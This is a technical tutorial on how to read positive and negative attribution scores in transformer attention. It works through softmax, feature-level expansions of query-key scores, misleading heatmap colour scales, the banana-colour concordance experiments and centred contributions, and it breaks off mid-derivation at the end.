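# Interpreting signed attribution scores in attention-based model explanations

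## Attention scores, attention weights and where signs come from

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It processes text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each position. Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku a text about visiting Aunt Sally that ended with a second "Aunt". The model was able to supply "Sally" because attention had carried the name forward from the earlier sentence.

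Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside models, often draw attention as a grid or as lines between positions. Many also attach positive and negative numbers to pairs of positions. Such a number, called a signed attribution, assigns part of a stated quantity to an input, a position or a component of the model. Attention pictures now reach well beyond specialists. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presented an interactive viewer for attention at the AI company Anthropic. A month later, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced that the public site Neuronpedia offered the viewer for 37 models and more than 36,000 attention heads.

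A negative score between two positions can mean at least four different things, but it never means a negative attention weight, because the attention formula produces only nonnegative weights.

### One attention head, step by step

The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and have their own matrices. The original model had eight heads per layer. The steps below follow one head.

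The position that receives information is the query position, here $i$. A position from which it can take information is a key position, here $j$. The head starts from the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the sum of a token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers at that position. Call this vector $x$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices:

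$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The results are the query vector, the key vector and the value vector. In the original model each had 64 entries, against 512 in the residual stream. (Many current models also adjust the query and key according to position, which changes the scores but none of the steps.)

Next comes the dot product of query and key: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite ones. Division by the square root of the vectors' length, $d_k$, gives the attention score:

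$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues justified the divisor by noting that if the entries of both vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has mean 0 and variance $d_k$. With 64 entries, a typical dot product has a magnitude of about 8, and a typical scaled score about 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the division, large products can push nearly all the weight onto one key early in training and leave the gradients poorly scaled. The divisor is positive, so it never changes a score's sign. Negative scores are ordinary under these assumptions because the mean is 0.

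The softmax function then turns the scores of one query into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}$$

Because $e$ raised to any real power is positive, the numerator and denominator are both positive, and so is every weight. Even a score of -5 produces a small positive weight. The weights of one query sum to 1. Apart from rounding, only masking produces weights of exactly 0. Language models block attention to later positions by replacing those scores with minus infinity before the softmax, and $e^{-\infty}$ is 0.

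Finally the head mixes the value vectors in proportion to the weights, multiplies by an output matrix, and the model adds the result to the residual stream at the query position:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Vaswani and colleagues wrote this last step for all heads at once, stacking their results and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals running each head separately and adding up the outputs, which is why we can discuss one head's contribution. They also observed that a head's work separates into two parts, with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determining where information comes from and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determining what arrives. Negative numbers can occur in both parts, and only the attention weights that join them cannot be negative.

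Papers use different names for these quantities. Elhage and colleagues call a head's attention weights its "attention pattern". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) calls the scores before softmax "attention logits". These can be confused with the model's output logits, which are its raw scores for each possible next token before conversion to probabilities.

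### Features, and a score as a sum of terms

An attention score is a single number, and a high one gives no reason for its height. To find a reason, researchers split the residual stream into features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, usually with a verbal label such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The common tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few entries of a large dictionary:

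$$x = b + \sum_f a_f d_f + \varepsilon$$

Here $d_f$ is the fixed direction of feature $f$, $a_f$ is its activation (how strongly the feature is present), $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. In the usual designs, $a_f$ is zero or positive, and it is zero for almost all features on any given token. In an October 2023 paper on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's researchers used the method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The scale has since grown, and Luger and colleagues used a related kind of dictionary with 10 million features in their work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

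The dot product is linear in each of its two vectors, so splitting the residual stream into a sum of components also splits the score into a sum of terms, each pairing one component on the query side with one on the key side. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. When both components are features with positive activations, the sign of their term depends on whether the head's matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ map the two feature directions to similar or opposed vectors.

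Lee and colleagues split scores more coarsely. They studied prompts that list which item is in which box and then ask for one of the items. They divided the query vector into a part that encodes the item's place in the list, a part that encodes its identity, and a remainder. Multiplying each part with a key gives one number, and the three numbers sum to that key's score. In the example they plot, some of the score comes from the remainder and is left unexplained. The split also depends partly on the analyst, because any overlap between the first two parts goes to whichever the analyst removes first.

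In an invented example with the same structure, one query has three keys, A, B and C, and each scaled score is the sum of three terms.

| | Key A | Key B | Key C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared term | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Match term | +1 | -1 | 0 |
| Third term | -0.5 | -0.5 | -2.5 |
| Attention score | 2.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 |
| $e$ to the power of the score | 12.18 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| Attention weight | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |

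The three exponentials sum to about 14.44, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights in the bottom row. Four of the nine terms and one of the three scores are negative, but none of the weights are. A key with a negative score still receives some attention. Key B has a positive score and key C a negative one, and both receive a small positive share. Key A receives 84 percent of the attention even though its third term is negative.

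### Four signed quantities

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that divide a model's prediction among its input features. They argue that the resulting numbers are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, including the choice of reference for comparison. Their survey leaves out most work on the internals of models, but this point applies fairly well to attention. When a cell for query $i$ and key $j$ is red or blue, the reader needs to know what reference its positive or negative value is measured against.

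A signed attribution score may be one term in an attention score. It then measures how much the attention score differs from what it would be without that term. For example, B's match term of -1 makes B's score one unit lower than the sum of its other two terms. The value applies to only one head. On a prompt asking whether a banana is yellow, Kamath and colleagues found that the pairing of banana features with yellow features raised the score in one group of heads and lowered it in another.

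An effect on an attention weight is the difference between the weight before and after a change, which can be a different prompt, an edited activation or a tiny change in a score. In an example from Luger and colleagues, a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head placed a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on an unrelated "a". When they replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight from the new country name to the same "a" was 0.08. The effect of the replacement is -0.79, although both weights are positive. Measured in the other direction, it is +0.79. Because the weights of a query sum to 1, the effects of any change sum to 0 over its keys. A map of such effects must therefore contain negative cells if it contains positive ones, even when every score went up.

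For an output contribution, someone has to choose an output first. It might be the logit for "Sally" or the activation of a feature in a later layer. If $u$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the chosen output, the contribution of key $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \, (u^{\top} W_O v_j)$$

The weight cannot be negative, so the sign comes entirely from the bracket. A positive number means that the vector the head carries from $j$ raises the chosen output, compared with carrying nothing from there. Kamath and colleagues compute a quantity of this type, called a head loading, for each head that connects a feature at one position to a feature at another. The sign depends on which output is chosen. A vector that raises the logit for "Yes" may lower the one for "No", and the same cell then changes colour between two pictures of the same computation.

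The last candidate is the gradient multiplied by the attention weight, $\alpha_{ij} \, \partial y / \partial \alpha_{ij}$, where $y$ is a chosen output, often the score of the predicted class. The gradient is the rate at which $y$ would change if this one weight grew slightly and everything else stayed fixed. If only linear steps lie between the head and $y$, the gradient is exactly $u^{\top} W_O v_j$ and the product equals the output contribution. Elhage and colleagues describe one such case, a one-layer attention-only model, where the logits are a linear function of the tokens once the analyst freezes the attention weights. Ordinary models have non-linear layers in between, so the gradient is valid only near the current values, and the product can differ from the direct output contribution in size and in sign. The gradient also describes a change that cannot occur under softmax, because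 one weight cannot grow while all the others stay fixed.

Experiments in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) suggest how often treating unsigned weights as signed could mislead a reader. They removed or masked the token or image region whose explanation value had the largest magnitude. If that value was positive, the model's confidence in its prediction should have dropped, so a rise counted as a violation. For raw attention weights, the violation rate was 31 percent on Yelp reviews, 28 percent on news topics and 40 percent on questions about images. For attention times gradient, it was 2, 3 and 6 percent.

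Liu and colleagues stress the importance of the sign, but it accounts for only part of the improvement in their comparison. When they multiplied attention by the absolute value of the gradient, which yields no negative numbers, violations still fell to 15, 7 and 25 percent. This is probably because the size of the gradient helps to pick out inputs that matter, and the input that matters most to a prediction more often supports it than opposes it. The full product, which keeps the signs, did much better than this version on all three datasets. The test covers only the top-ranked input of each example, on models that are now old, most of them not transformers.

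In one of their examples, a model classifies a Yelp review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage" as negative. "Horrible garbage" should receive a positive value because it supports that prediction, and "good service" should receive a negative one. Readers can easily forget that the sign is relative to the prediction, and if they take red to mean favourable wording, they will read the picture backwards.

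No rule relates the four signs to one another. At key A, the third term is -0.5 even though the attention weight is 0.844. Whether A raises or lowers some output depends on its value vector, which the table does not show. Luger and colleagues display these quantities separately in their viewer. The colour of a token shows the largest weight it places on any key, while separate lists break down the attention score and the head's output for a chosen pair.

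### How colour scales mislead

Heatmaps of signed numbers commonly use red for positive, blue for negative and white for zero. The way the software maps numbers to colours can make a number appear to have a sign it doesn't have, or hide its actual sign.

The most common problem is that each image is normalised separately. Suppose a program divides every number by the largest absolute value in the image. If it draws the match terms and the third terms of the example as separate images, the -1 at B and the -2.5 at C both appear as the darkest blue. In a single image, the -1 would appear at 40 percent of full strength. A common scale helps but is not always enough. Elhage and colleagues caution that query-key values are not comparable between different query vectors, and they see no clearly right way to normalise them.

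A midpoint other than zero is more misleading because it changes the apparent sign. Some plots stretch the colours from the smallest value to the largest and put white halfway. For the scores 2.5, 0.5 and -0.5, the halfway point is 1.0, so B's positive score of 0.5 turns blue. For the weights, the same method puts white at 0.443 and colours both B and C blue, so the plot seems to show negative attention weights, which cannot exist.

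Clipping gives every value beyond a limit the same colour as the limit. With limits of -1 and +1, the shared term of +2 looks the same as the match term of +1. A reader who adds up the columns by eye gets -0.5 for B and 0 for C and concludes that C has the higher score, but the true scores are 0.5 for B and -0.5 for C.

The data format of Anthropic's *headvis*, the public code for the viewer, also omits some values before any colour is applied. To keep files small, it stores only the largest weights in each row or those above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, key C in the example would not be stored, and its blank cell would mean a small weight rather than zero. The viewer also excludes the first position in the text when it computes maxima, so a head that places most of its weight there can look nearly inactive in the summary colours.

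## Reading a sign as raising or lowering the attention score

On the most literal reading, a signed cell is one term of an attention score. The term is positive if a pairing of query-side and key-side content raised the score and negative if it lowered the score. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic made the fullest case for this reading in July 2025.

Kamath and colleagues were filling a gap in their earlier work on attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's features influence one another. To keep those influences linear, they froze the attention weights in the earlier graphs at their observed values. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explicitly makes the same assumption in its result on tracing features through transcoders (sparse substitutes for a model's feed-forward layers), so that result does not cover how attention was routed. With frozen weights, a graph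 can show that Claude 3.5 Haiku produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", but not why a head attended there rather than to another word. Kamath and colleagues concede that this limitation made the graphs useless for many prompts.

### Expanding the score

Because the attention score is linear in each of the two positions' vectors, it multiplies out like a pair of brackets.

Normalisation gets in the way. Most models rescale the residual stream before a head reads it, dividing the vector by a measure of its own size and multiplying each entry by a learned gain. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the parts of the vector do not pass through separately. Kamath and colleagues therefore apply a linearised version of the layer to each feature vector. The usual way to linearise is to hold the divisor at the value it took on the actual prompt. What remains is a fixed matrix, $N_i$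 at the query position and $N_j$ at the key position, and any constant that the layer adds joins the bias. For any two vectors $u$ and $v$, define

$$B(u,v) = \frac{(N_i u)^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K (N_j v)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The vector at each position is a sum of active features, a bias $b$ and a reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. With $\hat{x}$ for the features and bias together, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{\sum_{f,g} a_f^{(i)} a_g^{(j)} B(d_f,d_g)}_{\text{feature-feature}} + \underbrace{\sum_f a_f^{(i)} B(d_f,b) + \sum_g a_g^{(j)} B(b,d_g)}_{\text{feature-bias}} + \underbrace{B(b,b)}_{\text{bias-bias}} + \underbrace{B(\varepsilon_i,\hat{x}_j) + B(\hat{x}_i,\varepsilon_j) + B(\varepsilon_i,\varepsilon_j)}_{\text{error}}$$

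The terms add up exactly to the score because the expansion consists only of multiplication. This would be true for any dictionary of features, including a bad one, which would have large error terms. The exact sum therefore guarantees only that the arithmetic is correct, and supporting the choice of features requires other evidence.

A feature-bias term that pairs the query-side bias with a key-side feature represents the head's standing preference for keys with that feature, whatever the query position contains. Kamath and colleagues found that, in heads that help to answer multiple-choice questions, the query-side bias interacted with "correct answer" features on the key side, so these heads were always inclined towards correct answers. The bias-bias term involves no features, and without positional effects it differs from key to key only through the divisor in the normalisation layer.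 It can be informative when there are positional effects. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a closely related term, the product of the mean query and the mean key, which shows whether a head spreads its attention over the whole sequence or keeps to the previous few tokens.

In the three-key example from the previous section, suppose that the divisor is the same at all three keys and that a single query-side feature with activation 2 produces both the shared term and the match term. Its coefficient with the key-side bias is +1, so the shared term is +2 at every key. At key A, a key-side feature has activation 1 and a coefficient of +0.5 with the query-side feature, so the match term is +1. At key B, a different key-side feature has activation 2 and a coefficient of -0.25, so the match term is -1. Neither key-side feature is active at key C, so the match term there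 is 0.

At B, then, the query-side feature contributes +2 through the bias and -1 through the match. Deleting it would lower B's score by 1, even though its only feature-feature term at B is negative. The sign of one term therefore doesn't establish the feature's overall effect, which matters in experiments because altering a feature alters all of its terms at once. Deleting a feature in a real model also changes the divisor in the normalisation layer. Where that layer only rescales, this multiplies all remaining terms by the same positive factor, which changes their sizes but not their signs.

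*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) wrote attention scores as sums of pairwise dot products between dictionary features before Kamath and colleagues did. It used dictionaries for the queries and keys themselves, which come after the normalisation step, so its expansion needs no frozen divisor. Kamath and colleagues used features of the residual stream and combined the expansion with a record of which heads carry each edge of an attribution graph. Researchers can use this record to decide which scores are worth expanding.

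### What fixes a term's sign

Since activations are never negative in the usual sparse autoencoders, a feature-feature term has the same sign as its coefficient $B(d_f,d_g)$. The coefficient depends on the prompt only through the two divisors, which are positive. In a model without positional effects in the score, the term for a given pair of features therefore has the same sign in a given head on every prompt. The prompt affects only whether the term appears and how large it is. Feature-bias terms behave the same way, but error terms can change sign because the error vector can point in a different direction at every token.

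This makes it possible to tabulate signs without running the model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) computed such pair scores for the open models Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Positive scores meant that the two features were aligned inside the head, and negative scores meant that they were anti-aligned. With no prompt to supply a divisor, Liu and Deng normalised each feature on its own, then used 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B to check whether this distorted the ranking of features. The average rank correlation with unnormalised scores was between 0.90 and 0.99 for query-side features and between 0.88 and 0.98 for key-side features. This suggests that normalising each feature separately changes the ranking little, but the check did not compare it with the normalisation that the model performs on real text.

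Liu and Deng also tested their weight-based scores by deleting features. They applied a simulated softmax to the scores to identify "query specialists", features that would give more than 95 percent of their attention to ten key-side features, and "key hubs", which would draw strong attention from many query-side features. They deleted each one on a prompt that activated it strongly and compared the effect with that of deleting a non-specialist feature of similar size at the same position. Across 35 sets of up to 100 pairs, the selected feature had the larger effect on attention in 93 to 100 percent of pairs for queries and 88 to 98 percent for keys. The weights evidently predict which features matter to a head. But the test measures how far attention moved after whole features were deleted, so it supports the signs of individual pairs only indirectly.

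Other ways of splitting the residual stream lose the simple rule about signs. One can divide the query-key matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ into its singular vectors, which are matched pairs of a query-side direction $u_r$ and a key-side direction $v_r$ with a nonnegative strength $\sigma_r$. Leaving aside normalisation and the factor $\sqrt{d_k}$, each term of the score is then

$$\sigma_r \, (u_r \cdot x_i)(v_r \cdot x_j)$$

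Either projection can be negative. With a strength of 0.5 and projections of -3 and -2, the term is +3. The sign of a single projection is arbitrary, because reversing both $u_r$ and $v_r$ leaves the matrix unchanged. An analyst who labels $u_r$ "mentions of France" and sees a positive term knows only that the two projections have the same sign, and both may point away from their labels.

The outputs of model components raise the same difficulty. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies one attention head in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. It splits the head's attention scores by the components that wrote to the residual stream, such as earlier attention heads and feed-forward layers, and further by chosen directions, including the one that raises the output logit of the correct name. A component can write along or against such a direction, so a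 positive term can come from two components that both write against their reference directions. Only the underlying vectors show whether this has happened. The study also splits the difference between the two names' scores rather than a single score, so a positive term means that the term raises one name's score relative to the other's.

The sign of a feature pair's contribution can also depend on the distance between the two tokens. Kamath and colleagues derive their expansion for plain attention layers and note that rotary position encoding, which is common in current models, adds positional information to the score that the residual stream does not contain. Rotary encoding turns the query and key vectors in many two-dimensional planes, at different speeds, through angles that grow with their positions in the text. The dot product then depends on the distance between the two positions.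 For example, if the vectors of two features align perfectly in a plane that turns by one radian per token, that plane's contribution is proportional to the cosine of the distance: 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at one token, -0.42 at two, -0.99 at three and 0.96 at six. Real features spread over many planes, some of which barely turn over hundreds of tokens, so a pair need not change sign with distance. If it does, a table of pair signs is incomplete without the distance. Liu and Deng's formula does not include distance, although both model families they studied use rotary encoding. Strictly, its signs apply to a position that attends to itself.

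### Yellow bananas and red ones

The clearest evidence for the literal reading comes from Kamath and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They found no clear evidence that the model first worked out the colour of a banana and then compared it with the stated colour, as they had expected.

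Working backwards from the answers, the researchers found a feature for plausible properties of things in the yellow case and a feature for discordant statements in the red case. Each was active on only one of the two prompts. Both received strong inputs from features at the word "banana", many of them generic noun features, but these inputs did not explain why the same word activated a different feature in each sentence.

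The difference lay in which heads carried the information. One group, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, carried it in the yellow case, and another group, the discordance heads, carried it in the red case. In both groups the attention scores came from colour features on the query side meeting banana features on the key side, with opposite signs:

| Feature pair | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
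|---|---|---|
| Yellow with banana | raises the score | lowers the score |
| Red with banana | lowers the score | raises the score |

When the colour fits, the concordance heads attend to "banana" and write "plausible" to the later position; when it doesn't, the discordance heads attend to the same word and write "discordant". The signed terms connect this difference in attention to the stated colour, whereas a plot of attention weights would show only that some heads attend to "banana" more than others.

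Kamath and colleagues report a second kind of evidence that does not involve prompts. Across pairs of features, the coefficients through $W_{QK}$ skewed positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ skewed the same way, and computing them requires no dictionary of features at all. An eigenvector $v$ is a direction that a matrix only stretches or reverses, so that $W_{QK} v = \lambda v$. If the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is a real number, then

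$$v^{\top} W_{QK} v = \lambda \, \lVert v \rVert^2$$

A positive eigenvalue means that the head raises the attention score when this direction appears at both positions, and a negative one means that it lowers the score. The July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) similarly explains positive eigenvalues as sets of features upweighting the corresponding sets on the other side. Bananas and yellowness are different directions, so the skew would explain the banana case only if their features overlap enough to count as a match for this head. The skew is consistent with the proposed mechanism but does not prove it.

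Kamath and colleagues tested this more directly with an intervention. Using the yellow prompt, they changed the query-side input to both groups of heads by strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature, a procedure known as steering. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, as the signs had predicted, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No", even at moderate steering strengths. General damage to the heads would be unlikely to move the two groups in opposite directions. Because the researchers changed both features together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from adding red and how much from removing yellow.

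In further interventions, scaling the output of even one concordance or discordance head could flip the answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect. Turning a "No" into a "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning a "Yes" into a "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, all of which must be right, while one strong sign of discordance is enough to reject it. They offer this only as a possible explanation, and the experiments do not establish it.

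The same heads took part in arithmetic. Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "No" when the 5 became a 6. At the token "23", features for numbers separated by an interval of 5 interacted with features for "5" or "6" at the second number. With "5", these interactions raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, and with "6" the signs reversed. Again, there was no clear evidence that the model first computed 23 or 24 and then compared the result with the stated answer. This evidence consists of attention patterns and attributions, so it is weaker than the evidence from the banana case, but it makes it less likely that the pattern of signs was specific to the banana question.

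### Two further interventions

In the Aunt Sally example, heads at the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally" partly because they favored names in general and partly because of features for names of aunts and uncles. To test the effect of these features, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads most responsible for carrying "Sally" forward, about 3 to 10 percent of all heads, and reduced the features at "Sally" only where these heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names, as expected from the features' positive terms.

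They think so many heads were necessary because later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When they froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. So removing a positive term from only one head may leave the model's answer unchanged, even though the term does raise that head's score.

The multiple-choice test used a question about the year the Second World War ended, with B (1945) as the right option. The heads that selected B attended to it because of the "correct answer" feature on its tokens. Kamath and colleagues weakened that feature at B and, in two other versions, also strengthened it at A or at C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism. Moving the feature to a wrong option is a stricter test than deleting it. Deletion could have hurt the answer in many ways, but only a feature that really attracts these heads should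 be able to redirect them to a chosen wrong answer.

### Neither similarity nor relevance

The sign of a term does not, in general, show whether two features are related, because the head's matrices transform the features before comparing them and can map any direction close to any other. People tend to misread a positive term as meaning that the two features are alike, and a negative one as meaning that they have nothing to do with each other.

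In the discordance heads, the term for red and banana is positive because the two clash. Another positive case comes from a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small). The heads that turned "small" into "large" relied on features for "opposite" on the query side and features for adjectives on the key side. The two kinds of feature have little in common, since the first describes a request and the second a part of speech. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to produce the French for "large" and began to offer synonyms of "small".

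Two pairs of features can each match well while the cross terms between the pairs are weak. For a text about an Aunt Mary Sue, the heads that found "Sue" combined two separate interactions, one between "Mary" features and features for the token after "Mary", and one between aunt-or-uncle features on both sides. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak, even though all of these features relate to the same person.

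A weak term of this kind is close to zero, as it would be if the pair were irrelevant to the head. A clearly negative term indicates that the head responds to the pair by lowering the score. Luger and colleagues found a head whose matrices changed the average similarity between countries and their own cities from 0.17 in the residual stream to -0.47, so the head avoids the cities most closely related to a country. The November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a case that affected behaviour, in which negative interactions between a refusal feature and features for harmful content kept heads from attending to the correct answer.

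### Finding the negative terms

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains attention scores, but not how the scores of different keys compete, which also affects the attention weights and is covered in the next section. To understand why a head attended to one position, a researcher may need to know what kept it from attending to others. The negative terms that would show this are available at every position, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to pick out the important ones, so they found the inhibitory effects they report by manual inspection.

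This is laborious because the expansion has so many terms. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, there are 10,000 feature-feature terms for one head and one key, or 10,404 with the bias and error terms. Sorting by magnitude shortens the list at a given key, but the researcher still has to choose which key to examine. In the workflow that Kamath and colleagues describe, the researcher starts from an edge in the attribution graph, and an edge exists because a head attended. A term that prevented attention is likely to be at a position with no edge worth examining.

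Perhaps only a few of the terms matter. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports that the coefficients between features are quite sparse, and in one of its example texts a single pair far outweighs all the others. Where only a few terms matter, a researcher could search the weights for strongly negative pairs before looking at any prompt. Some heads are more complicated. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) tries to replace attention behaviour with readable rules, but leaves cases where the rule depends on the balance of positive and negative interactions at each position to future work.

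Even a complete list of negative terms would need sorting. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe early experiments in which they trained pairs of query-side and key-side features to reproduce a model's attention. Around a thousand features accounted for nearly all of the reproduced attention. When the training covered several heads and left the signs unconstrained, about half of the remaining features added negative scores and half added positive ones, with no net effect on how well the attention patterns were reproduced. They found this puzzling and suspected a fault in the design of their features. Viewed alone, one of those negative contributions would have looked like inhibition.

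## Reading signs against competing key positions

A large term in an attention score can leave the attention weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between one query's scores. If a term adds 2 to the score at every key, it does not help explain why a head attended to key A, even though a literal reading of the +2 at A would suggest that it does. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) built a method around this point in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They argue that, under softmax, a contribution matters only to the extent that it raises one key's score relative to its competitors' scores.

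### Terms that cancel

Fix one query position, and write $s_j$ for its score at key $j$ and $\alpha_j$ for the resulting weight. Adding the same number $c$ to every score gives

$$\frac{e^{s_j+c}}{\sum_l e^{s_l+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_j}}{e^c \sum_l e^{s_l}} = \alpha_j$$

The factor $e^c$ cancels, so the attention weights don't change. In the three-key example, subtracting 3 from each score turns 2.5, 0.5 and -0.5 into -0.5, -2.5 and -3.5. All three scores are now negative, but A still receives 84 percent of the attention. A reader therefore can't infer anything about a key's share of attention from the sign of its score without knowing the other scores.

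Some parts of a score are the same at every key by construction. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, write out the score for the language model GPT-2 small, whose heads add a learned offset to each query vector and each key vector. Apart from the factor $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score is

$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q\cdot b_K$$

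The products $(W_Q x_i)\cdot b_K$ and $b_Q\cdot b_K$ do not contain $x_j$, so they are the same for every key and cancel in the softmax, whatever their sign. The product $b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j)$ varies with the key, so it does not cancel. A head's standing preference, such as the one for "correct answer" features, therefore affects where it attends, but a query-side feature paired with a fixed key-side vector does not.

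There are two exceptions. The first is Pythia, a family of open models that combines these offsets with rotary position encoding, and for which Franco and colleagues also expand the score. The rotation also applies to the key's offset, so the offset's product with the query differs between keys and acts as a preference for certain distances. The second is the constant in a sparse autoencoder, which is a different vector from the head's own offset. It enters before the normalisation layer, whose divisor differs from key to key, so its terms cancel only approximately.

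Cancellation can reverse a conclusion drawn from scores alone. In the example, deleting the query-side feature behind the shared and match terms lowers B's score by 1, from 0.5 to -0.5, but it lowers A's score by 3, from 2.5 to -0.5, and B's attention weight rises from 0.114 to 0.468. The feature therefore raised B's score but cut its attention weight by about three quarters.

### Removing one term at a time

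Removing each term from all three keys and recomputing the softmax gives these weights:

| Term removed | Its values at A, B and C | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Shared term | +2, +2, +2 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Match term | +1, -1, 0 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
| Third term | -0.5, -0.5, -2.5 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

The shared term is the largest positive term at A, but removing it leaves the attention weights unchanged. The third term is negative at A, yet removing it reduces A's weight, because the term lowers C's score by 2.5 and A's by only 0.5. Without it, A scores 3 and C scores 2, so A's lead over C shrinks from 3 to 1.

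A term that is 0 at a position can still affect that position's weight. The match term is 0 at C, but removing it raises C's weight from 0.042 to 0.063, because the term had been raising A's weight and so lowering C's.

The literal reading is still correct about scores, since the third term does lower A's score by 0.5. But a reader who sees only the terms at A will wrongly conclude that the shared term is the main reason the head attended there and that the third term reduced that attention.

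### Contrasts between two keys

The simplest way to bring in the competition is to compare two keys directly. Dividing one weight by the other removes the softmax denominator:

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_k} = e^{s_j - s_k}$$

The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between their weights. A's score is 2 above B's and 3 above C's, so A receives about 7.4 times as much attention as B and about 20 times as much as C. Each term contributes $c_j - c_k$ to the difference, and these contributions add up to it exactly.

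| | Shared term | Match term | Third term | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rather than B | 0 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| A rather than C | 0 | +1 | +2 | 3 |

The match term alone explains why the head scored A higher than B, but the third term accounts for two thirds of A's lead over C. Whether the third term favours A therefore depends on which position A is compared with.

*Copy Suppression* used this type of contrast when it broke the difference between two names' scores into parts. In its prompts, the other name was an obvious rival. In ordinary text the analyst has to choose a rival, and a query with 1,000 keys allows 999 contrasts for the key of interest, many of them against keys that were never likely to receive much attention. Swapping the two keys also reverses every sign, so readers can't interpret a plot of contrasts unless it notes which key comes first.

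### The effect of a term on one weight

To measure a key against all its competitors at once, suppose that a term with values $c_j$ grows slightly, so that each score becomes $s_j + t c_j$ for a small $t$. Taking the logarithm of the weight gives

$$\ln \alpha_j(t) = s_j + t c_j - \ln \sum_k e^{s_k + t c_k}$$

Differentiating at $t = 0$ and multiplying by $\alpha_j$ gives the rate at which the weight changes:

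$$\frac{d\alpha_j}{dt} = \alpha_j \Big( c_j - \sum_k \alpha_k c_k \Big)$$

The bracket is the centred contribution, which is the term's value at this key minus its attention-weighted average over all keys. The weight in front is positive, so the score has the same sign as the centred contribution. The centred contribution can also be written as $\sum_k \alpha_k (c_j - c_k)$, which averages the two-key contrasts, weighting each rival by the attention it receives.

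The shared term averages 2, and its centred contribution is 0 at every key. The match term averages 0.73, so the +1 at A becomes +0.27, the -1 at B becomes -1.73, and the 0 at C becomes -0.73. The third term averages -0.58. Its value of -0.5 at A is above that average and becomes +0.08, which agrees with the removal experiment. Its value at B is also -0.5, and it raises the weight there too.

The formula gives the correct signs here, but the sizes are off. Multiplied by A's weight, the centred contributions predict that A would lose 0.228 without the match term and 0.071 without the third term. The actual losses are 0.376 and 0.179. The reason is saturation, which becomes visible when the formula compares the key with the other keys only:

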